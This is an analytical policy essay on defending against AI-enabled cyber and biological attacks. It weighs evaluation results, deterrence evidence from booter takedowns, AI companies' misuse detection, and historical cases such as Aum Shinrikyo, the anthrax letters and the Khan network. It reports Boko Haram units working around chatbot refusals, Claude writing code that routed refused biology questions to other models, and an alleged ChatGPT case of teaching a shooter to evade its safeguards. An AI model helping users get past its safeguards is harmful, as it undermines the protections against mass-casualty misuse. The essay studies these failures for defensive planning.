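The best models keep improving while defenders prepare, but every comparison so far assumes that defenders are preparing for a known capability. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called this a significant improvement. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

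AISI's Zero Energy test imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. Unlike in the earlier test, AISI planted no weaknesses. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

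The test was easier than attacking a real network in some ways and harder in others. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But the simulated company had none of the forgotten old machines that make most real networks easier to attack, and AISI said the models could probably do more than it had measured.

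Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

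AISI has also had to revise its forecasts. It tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An organisation planning a year ahead would have expected tasks to become 2.8 times as long on the first estimate and 5.9 times as long on the second. At the faster rate, a lead of four to seven months lets the best closed models handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can.

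Progress is uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found that success on the company's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge at the most difficult level.

The faster models improve, the sooner a defender's list of flaws found with one of them becomes incomplete. Repairs remain useful, as do measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw, such as taking unnecessary systems off the internet and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. According to Engadget, Haigh said that his advice wasn't new, only more urgent. An organisation with a few months and a small budget should therefore probably start with these measures and leave the search for subtle new flaws to its software suppliers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat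 warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare.

### What would settle the question

The most useful date to record would be when an open-weight model first solves Zero Energy. Two closed models have already passed AISI's version of the test, and AISI can run new open models on it as they appear. If one succeeds within about six months of the closed models, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate for hacking. A gap of two years would favour Hendrycks and colleagues, and would suggest that the largest improvements are harder to copy than earlier ones. In July, AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

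That date means little without a count of what defenders have finished by then. Anthropic could publish one consistent ledger that lists when each serious flaw was discovered and fixed, and estimates how many users have installed the fix. If repairs are still arriving steadily when the restriction ends, a longer restriction would have been worthwhile. If repairs had nearly stopped months earlier, more delay would achieve little, and the money should go to maintainers and the owners of old systems.

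Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money by giving an older public model and a restricted one the same budget, having them search the same programs, and asking maintainers to judge the reports without knowing which model produced them. They could also compare break-ins at Glasswing's partners with those at similar organisations that Anthropic did not admit, though the partners are large companies with good security teams and would probably have done better anyway.

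Biology needs its own measurements, starting with a new version of the laboratory trial with novices, in which some participants use the best open-weight model without safeguards and others use the best closed one. If both groups do equally well, restricting closed models provides no extra time at that stage of an attack. Governments could measure their preparation with a drill that times how long it takes to get working respirators to every power station, water plant and hospital in one region, and repeat it a year later. Cutting the time from four months to two weeks would show that a country could use the delay, while a government that made no progress would need to explain why.

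## Are attackers caught in time, and does it deter others?

Even with time to prepare, defenders have to notice attackers. The case for detection and deterrence assumes that defenders catch many attackers early and that news of this discourages others. Researchers have measured deterrence most carefully for a fairly minor crime, selling attacks that knock websites offline. Most of the evidence on AI misuse comes from the companies that sell AI.

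### Six weeks of fewer attacks

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Anyone can order one from a "booter", a website that sells short attacks by subscription, often for $20 a month or less. Police believe most customers are minors. Some want to beat opponents in online games, and others want to disrupt school exams.

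On December 14, 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six alleged operators in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. In May 2023 they seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared four separate counts of attacks over two years. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, so the study was not fully independent.

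Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured servers that answer a small request with a large reply. The attacker forges the victim's address on the request so that the reply goes to the victim. Two of the counts come from decoy servers that imitate these machines. The table shows what happened after the December seizure. Its last column gives the coefficients of the researchers' model, converted to percentages. The model allows for trend and season.

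| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Modelled fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, decoy servers run from Cambridge | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot, another set of decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, alerts from a security company's customers | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four falls were statistically significant, though the fall in the Hopscotch count could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 62%. Attacks returned to their old level within about six weeks. If the Hopscotch count stayed at 25,000 a week throughout that time, the seizure prevented about 120,000 recorded attacks, fewer than would occur in three ordinary weeks. That estimate may be too high, because two of the counts also fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. The May seizure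 had no significant effect on any count.

The market recovered because replacements were easy to find. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and most used nearly the same address as before. All 11 booters seized in May came back. At least a quarter of visitors already knew of more than one booter. The two largest services, which by their own figures carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both operations. New small booters made up for the rest of the loss.

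An earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 booter addresses in December 2018, had a similar result. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues examined traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Requests to the servers that amplify attacks fell at once, but the traffic reaching victims did not fall significantly. Cambridge researchers using decoy servers did find fewer attacks for a few weeks, so the size of the effect depends partly on where one measures it.

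A much cheaper measure, which cost a few thousand pounds, had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned people in Britain who searched for such attacks that they were illegal. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, found that attacks on British targets stayed level for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, so a worldwide lull is unlikely to explain the result. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

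### What AI companies catch

Anthropic reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. One operator can hold many accounts, so the number of attackers may not have grown eightfold. Anthropic found a single reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

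The company's September 2026 threat report is more informative, because it describes how long some users went on before Anthropic stopped them.

| User | How long the misuse ran | What the user did in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion group using a victim's stolen access key | About three weeks | Attacked other organisations and broke into a French retail chain |
| Lone French-speaking activist, also using stolen keys | A month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
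| Researcher planning experiments on bird flu | Several weeks | Exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models |
| Reseller with more than a dozen customers | Days | Exchanged tens of thousands of messages; one customer drafted a grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour |

Some of the group's break-ins took about three hours. A ban after three weeks comes too late to prevent such a theft, but it may prevent later ones if the attacker has no other account.

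The report includes five cases of scientists who hid their countries while seeking help with pathogens or toxins. One case involved a platform for chikungunya researchers, whose operator returned within days of a ban. Anthropic later found that the operator had changed the software to send biology questions directly to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written much of that code because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude had also helped edit the results of the chikungunya research.

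In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. The filters blocked little of the work of two other scientists, who studied venoms and toxins, because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge expert work on new compounds. Anthropic banned those accounts for breaking its rules on which countries it serves. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules.

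### Counting the ones that got away

Every case in a threat report is one the company eventually found. A company that reports 50 catches may have caught 50 of 55 attackers or 50 of 5,000. Reported detection times are also too short, because they leave out attackers who are still undetected. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical even of the ones it caught.

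Outsiders sometimes find operations that a company has missed. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators tracking the Wagner mercenary group. With enough such tips, one could estimate how many operations a company misses, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company finds 20 operations, journalists find ten by other means, and four appear on both lists. The company found 40% of the journalists' operations, so its 20 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 50. If both groups mostly find careless attackers, the overlap will be misleadingly large and the estimate too low. This method would require companies to let an auditor compare their lists with those of outside investigators.

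Forum posts are another source of evidence, though they cover a different population. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde examined more than 100 million posts from underground forums and found that a lack of skill still limited what criminals could do with AI, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*. Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal used its coding tool to extort 17 organisations, but the researchers did not see that pattern across the wider underground, CoinGeek reported. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic picked an exceptional case, while forums attract many low-level offenders and capable criminals have little reason to describe their methods there.

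### Boko Haram's AI units

Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich studied users whom AI companies failed to stop. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons, design explosives and review operations afterwards.

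Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected Boko Haram commanders and supplied laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which can hide a user's location. Both main factions set up units to manage accounts and paid subscriptions. Commanders sent these units questions and received the answers from them. When a model refused a request, trained members worked around the restriction or asked the trainers for help. When a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

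The pattern should be easier to notice when a few people ask all of a faction's questions, but spreading the questions over six companies makes it harder. This supports RAND's argument for sharing warning signs between companies.

The study relies on former members' memories, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks or test the newest safeguards. The AI's advice was not always good. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

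The study is strong evidence that detection was slow. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024, although HSToday dates some of the training to as late as 2025. The findings came out in July 2026. In the replies reported in tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, no company mentioned noticing the group earlier. Google said Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, and Meta said the findings mostly concerned older models. Anthropic said no company could prevent every attempt alone.

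GNET (2026), a network of extremism researchers, argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and rogue AI, and give too little attention to terrorists. Safeguards should already have blocked some of Boko Haram's requests, such as those about explosives. Others were general questions that a filter for catastrophic weapons would not be designed to block.

### A warning that stayed inside the company

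In June 2025, about eight months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated system flagged the person responsible, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI's rule for doing so required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Its leaders decided that the messages did not meet that standard, and the company banned the account without telling the police.

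On February 10, 2026, the user killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, five of them pupils aged 12 or 13, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. If OpenAI had shared the violent scenes it had read, officers could have considered them alongside this history, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

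The imminence test suits emergencies, when officers have to leave at once. Messages written eight months before an attack will rarely meet it. A company could use a lower threshold for a milder response, in which a specialist police unit checks the person's name against firearms records and earlier visits, and contacts them only if something matches.

OpenAI justified its caution by citing users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause, and a spokesperson warned of "unintended consequences from overly broad referrals". The public knows about this account because its owner killed people. Working out how many innocent people a lower threshold for referrals would expose to the police requires knowing how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar messages and how many of their owners harmed anyone.

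Later reports also raised doubts about the ban. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published journalist Mark Follman's account of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which also appeared in Canada as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). He alleges that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its own safeguards. He does not disclose his sources, as The Canadian Press notes in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

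Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, reports a further allegation that the chatbot gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If any of those conversations took place after June 2025, the ban did not end the shooter's access.

It is unclear how much has changed. In February OpenAI said it was reviewing when to refer users to the police. Canada's minister for AI questioned whether voluntary standards were enough, and the government could consider rules on when AI companies must report threats, according to Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026). In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, and it alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming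 Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

### Who gives up

The same booter seizures provide the strongest evidence that deterrence can last. The number of attacks recovered in six weeks, but 23 of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never returned. The others came back on replacement sites that drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Some operators tried to sell their source code or looked for ordinary programming work.

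Opinions on a large hacking forum also changed after the seizures. Five years earlier, members had mostly said the British police lacked the skill to catch anyone. Now more of them feared arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024 and identified 300 users for further action. Vu and colleagues' attack counts stop in June 2023, so they do not measure the effect of these later operations.

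These results apply to people who took few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or VPNs, and none came through Tor, a network that hides its users' identity. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the Cambridge researchers argue that pushing booters out of the reach of teenagers and gamers, and leaving them to committed criminals, would itself be a success. That is right for an offence whose harm comes from many small attacks, but where one successful attack could kill thousands, committed attackers account for most of the danger.

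Well-funded users of AI have mostly changed their methods when caught. The Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities and train its own models. After Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up on that model when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and one from a rival company because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker.

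No comparable study covers casual misusers of AI, who most resemble booter customers. An AI company could run one by adapting the British advertisements, showing a legal warning to a random half of the users whose requests it blocks and comparing how many in each half try again over the next six months. The company would also need to look for signs that the same users had returned under new accounts.

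## Which layer fails first, and against whom

The studies of website attacks cover thousands of offenders who each did little harm. Attackers who could kill thousands of people are much rarer, and most evidence on how defences perform against them comes from investigations after the event. Investigators have documented three cases unusually well: a cult that made nerve gas, the anthrax letters of 2001, and a network that sold nuclear technology to governments.

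### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the cult should hasten the end of the world. In late 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Police had a tip from a follower but did not solve the case for more than five years, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the police investigation of the cult.

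In early 1990 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, as Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with imprisoned members. It resumed its weapons work in 1992.

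In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) report in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* that neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell on July 1 alone. Environmental health officials asked to inspect the building, and the cult refused. The officials collected some of the fluid running down its walls and refrigerated it, but no laboratory tested it for pathogens until after November 1999. The cult had used a strain that vets use to vaccinate animals, and a later survey of local doctors found no human cases.

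On June 27, 1994, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting three judges hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died. Police at first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home. Twelve days later, a strong smell spread from the cult's compound near Mount Fuji. Police came but were refused entry and took the matter no further, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). But by early August, police had traced a purchase of chemicals suitable for making sarin to a company linked to the cult.

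On November 16 a police laboratory reported a breakdown product of sarin in soil from outside the compound. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives the dates of what followed. Nine days after the result, Kakimi's bureau had a plan to send 600 investigators to search the cult's premises within two to three months. On December 15 senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and judged it premature. On February 24 the bureau decided to go ahead in early March. Police eventually settled on March 22, but were still arguing about the arrangements on March 19.

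On March 20, 1995, cult members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. More than 6,000 people were hurt and 14 died, the last in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Police searched the cult's compound two days later and had arrested 398 followers by September.

Detection failed first, in 1989, when police did not connect the Sakamoto murders to the cult. That weakened deterrence, because the cult learned it could kill without consequences. By November 1994 detection had recovered, but police were slow to act on what they knew. The raid came 126 days after the laboratory result, and 71 of those days passed between the meeting where officials judged a search premature and the decision to go ahead. Under the original plan, police would have searched the compound at least 23 days before the subway attack.

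Kakimi has given several reasons for the delay. Investigators lacked the evidence to arrest anyone in the two kidnapping cases on which they planned to base the search. Only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and Tokyo's much larger force could not join until the cult abducted a man in the capital on February 28. Officials also feared for officers entering a building full of nerve agent and needed protective clothing from the military. An earlier raid might also have provoked an earlier attack. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid that press reports had led him to expect.

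### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The first known letters were postmarked September 18 and the second group October 9.

One of the first anthrax letters of 2001 reached a New York media company, where staff put it in a file for hate mail. When an employee developed anthrax, the company sent the city's laboratory a different letter, which tested negative. The anthrax letter tested positive on October 12, according to *Laboratory Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism, New York City, 2001*, 24 days after the first letters were postmarked and three days after the second batch. The test contaminated the laboratory and exposed three of its staff. The attorney general then asked Americans to report suspicious mail, and a surge of samples kept the laboratory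 busy for another six weeks.

Investigators took far longer to name a culprit. They first focused on the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official case summary, which attributes the slow start to the limits of the available science. By 2007, new genetic methods had traced the spores to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had helped the FBI examine spores from one of the letters. In August 2008 officials announced that they had been about to charge him when he took his own life. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

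No court ever tested that conclusion. Other scientists had access to the flask, and the FBI ruled them out through ordinary detective work. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The review also found a genetic link to the flask, but a weaker one than the Justice Department had suggested.

If the FBI was right that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist who worked with anthrax, prevention failed first, because locks and access rules do little against someone whose job is to handle the material. If it was wrong, nobody knows which defence failed first, and the sender may still be free. Antibiotics and precautions in handling mail limited the harm, but no defence is known to have stopped the letters, and the sender seems to have stopped voluntarily. Investigators took almost seven years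 to announce a culprit.

### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in May 1972 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that Khan visited an enrichment plant within a week, without clearance but with his employer's consent. In 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to more advanced designs, which he was helping to translate.

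Prevention therefore failed first, but detection worked quickly. Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he arrived because he asked about technical matters outside his work. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could learn more by watching him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, dated these decisions to 1975 and 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

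Punishment failed too. A Dutch court sentenced Khan to four years in prison in his absence, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment work. Nine months later it offered to waive them because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

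In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and over the following years he supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Western intelligence services missed the change because they thought he was working only on Pakistan's own bomb. They suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s but did little about it, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. The network also hid its purpose from many suppliers. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts, and its representatives said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai.

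By 2000 American intelligence had partly penetrated Khan's network. In October 2003 American and Italian officials quietly removed five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), the seizure gave the United States and Britain proof they could show without exposing all their sources. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and was pardoned and put under house arrest.

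Detection, and a seizure that relied on it, finally stopped Khan nearly 28 years after he left the Netherlands and about 16 years after his first dealings with Iran. But Turkish-made parts on the same ship escaped the search and reached Libya, which reported them, and Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought. None of Khan's collaborators spent more than four and a half years in prison, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2011).

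### Four kinds of attacker

The table compares the three cases with a lone novice, who has neither an organisation nor relevant training.

| Attacker | Prevention | Deterrence | Detection | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised group (Aum) | Strong in biology, where the cult lacked skill; weak against chemicals it could buy | Worked in 1990, then weakened as crimes went unpunished | Good at producing signals, slow to connect them | Raids broke up the group, but after the attack |
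| Insider (the letters, if the FBI was right) | Weak, because the insider has permission to use the material | Did not stop the letters | Weak before the attack; sick patients and a tested letter revealed it | Limited the harm |
| Supplier to states (Khan) | Weak; export controls had gaps in several countries | Weak while a government protected him | Strong at the beginning and end, with a long gap between | Stopped the Libyan sale, but could not recover designs already sold |
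| Lone novice | Probably the strongest layer | Weak if the novice expects to die or doesn't fear prison | Depends on whether the novice has to ask, buy or tell anyone | Works as well as against anyone else using the same weapon |

The evidence for the novice's row is weaker than for the others because no comparable case exists. The row relies on RAND's judgement about lone attackers and on the laboratory trial with novices. But the trial's participants did not choose their own methods, and a novice who only wants to kill a few people can pick an easier weapon.

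Prevention worked least well against the most skilled or best-connected attackers, much as in the earlier arithmetic with ten experts. Response to an outbreak depends far less on who caused it. Doctors treat anthrax the same way whether it came from a cult or a government laboratory.

### How one layer can weaken another

The evidence that the layers interfere with one another is mostly arguments and single cases. For example, critics of strict AI refusals argue that refusals send people to tools that nobody monitors. The operator of the chikungunya platform did switch tools, sending other companies' models the questions that Claude refused. Nobody has published a count of users who switch in this way.

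In general, stricter refusals help only if the share of departing attackers who give up is larger than the share that monitoring would have caught, so a company would need to measure both. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a company's model and monitoring catches 40 of them. The company then makes its refusals stricter. Thirty attackers give up, 50 move to an open-weight model where nobody can see them, and 20 stay, of whom monitoring catches eight. The defences now stop 38 attackers instead of 40, because only 37.5% of the 80 who left gave up, while monitoring would have caught 40% of them.

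If monitoring caught only 10 of the original 100, the same change would raise the number stopped from 10 to 32. Boko Haram's years of using commercial chatbots suggest that the lower detection rate is more realistic, so strict refusals probably still help, though they will help less as monitoring improves. The people who give up are also likely to be the least capable, so the calculation may overstate the benefit.

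Moving elsewhere can also leave the attacker worse off. Bleek thinks Aum avoided the official collections that supply microbes to laboratories because it feared investigators could trace an order. It had to get its anthrax another way and ended up with a harmless vaccine strain. Someone who moves to an open-weight model gives up much less, if RAND's tests are right.

Case histories show that both secrecy and early disclosure can do harm, but no study has measured how much. Banks cannot repair the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding unless they replace the affected systems. In the Khan case, some prosecutors did not know what investigators in other countries had learned about the prosecutors' own citizens. But Albright and Hinderstein suspect that officials announced the ship seizure too early, which gave members of the network time to destroy evidence. A warning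 can therefore be most useful if it goes quickly to the people who can act on it and reaches the public later.

Penalties can silence the people detection depends on. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan, told Dutch officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman lost his job, and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found decades later that his employer had concealed the real reason. Urenco (2020), the uranium company whose technology Khan had taken, responded by pointing to its current system for reporting concerns. The case doesn't show how many others stayed silent after seeing what happened to him.

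A company that expects a lawsuit over every dangerous user it finds has a reason not to look hard, but one that faces no penalty has little reason to look either. Albright and Hinderstein argue that many of Khan's suppliers were in the second position, since they risked nothing by accepting a cover story. This suggests penalising companies that fail to check or report, and protecting those that report promptly.

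In the Aum case, the requirements for punishing suspects delayed the response. Police wanted enough evidence to make arrests before they searched, a rule that is sensible for most crimes and protects innocent people. Kakimi later said that police could have searched before completing their investigations, because they suspected the cult had sarin. A special warrant for suspected weapons of mass destruction, requiring a judge's approval but less proof than an arrest, might resolve the conflict.

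### How one layer can strengthen another

Detecting an attack shows defenders what to repair. Takahashi and colleagues' study of the fluid from 1993 was the first to show that a precise way to distinguish anthrax strains could help investigators, and the method helped again with the 2001 letters. After Khan was exposed, the UN Security Council required every member state to outlaw the spread of such weapons to terrorists and other private groups, and to control exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, agreed that members should be able to refuse suspicious sales even of items not on a control list.

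Nobody has measured how many sales these reforms prevented. RUSI's article reports that no network quite like Khan's appeared in the following two decades, but that Iran and North Korea kept buying parts illicitly for themselves. The closest thing to a measurement in biology is the repair of DNA screening software after a Microsoft study tested it with redesigned toxins.

Repairs can miss the real weakness if attribution is slow. Harris writes in *Dual-Use Threats* that international efforts after the 2001 attacks concentrated on keeping biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. The FBI did not announce until 2008 that its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist inside the US government's own defence programme. By then, governments had spent seven years building defences, mostly against outsiders. Those defences were worth having, but their designers were guessing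 about where the letters had come from.

In a simple model of an attacker's decision, fast response should also discourage attacks by reducing the expected gain. Aum does not fit this model well. Years of failed attacks did not discourage the cult, although fear of the police did, at least for a time. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, who led the interview study of its former members, found the police "remarkably lax" but also found that their occasional actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

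Fear of a raid led the cult to dismantle its weapons sites in 1990 but to attack the subway in 1995. One likely reason is that by 1995 it had a working weapon and had already killed with it. It also had more warning. The Yomiuri Shimbun had reported the sarin residue on its front page on January 1, as the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan recounts, and the cult had six followers in the Tokyo police. If this explanation is right, police should act against a group's early crimes openly and often, but once the group is armed they should move quickly and without warning.

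Libya's decision offers some evidence that detection lowers an attacker's expected gain. The seizure showed Muammar Gaddafi how much Western governments knew, and he renounced his programme two months later. He also had other reasons to want better relations with the West, so the seizure does not fully explain his decision.

### Failures between layers

Detection failed first against Aum, while prevention failed first against Khan and, if the FBI was right, against the letter-writer. But most of the avoidable delay came after someone had noticed something, when one organisation had to act on what another knew.

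| Case | What someone already had | What had to happen next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, 1993 | Fluid from the cult's headquarters | A test for pathogens | More than six years |
| Aum, 1994 | Laboratory evidence of sarin | A police search | 126 days |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | A contaminated letter | A laboratory test | Up to 24 days |
| Khan, 1970s | Evidence of suspicious questions | An arrest | Never happened before he left |

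The people on each side of these gaps often had sensible reasons for what they did. Health officials were investigating a smell and found no obvious danger. Detectives wanted a case that would stand up in court. American intelligence officers wanted to follow Khan to his contacts. OpenAI judged the Tumbler Ridge user's messages by a standard meant for emergencies and did not pass on its warning. In the Aum case, most of what Schwartau calls reaction time was spent making decisions, which faster police travel would not have shortened.

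Organisations could agree beforehand what evidence obliges whoever receives it to act, and by when. A health office could arrange in advance to send any unexplained spray to a laboratory that tests for pathogens. Police could be required to decide within a week of a confirmed trace of nerve agent whether to search, with a minister's written approval needed for any delay. Such rules would lead to some unnecessary tests and searches, which matters less when the signal is as rare as sarin than when it is as common as an angry message to a chatbot.

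The cases also show that waiting is sometimes right. American and British intelligence watched the Khan network from 2000 to 2003 and learned when to seize a shipment that proved its guilt. But watching works only if someone will eventually act and the target can do little harm in the meantime. The Dutch and Americans could no longer control that harm once Khan had left with the blueprints.

### What three failures can prove

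People study these cases because the defences failed, so the cases are a biased sample. Suppose police and laboratories pass on 95% of serious warnings in time, and only the plots behind the other 5% become famous. Every famous case would then involve a lost or delayed warning, even though the system nearly always worked. The cases show that these failures can be disastrous, but not how common they are.

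Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Senate investigators credited one analyst, Kyle Olson, with predicting in January 1995 that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway. Nobody has counted the analysts whose confident predictions were wrong. Much of Kakimi's account comes, thirty years later, from the official responsible for the delay. The record is also incomplete because investigators uncovered only a small part of Aum's biological programme, according to *Anthrax revisited*.

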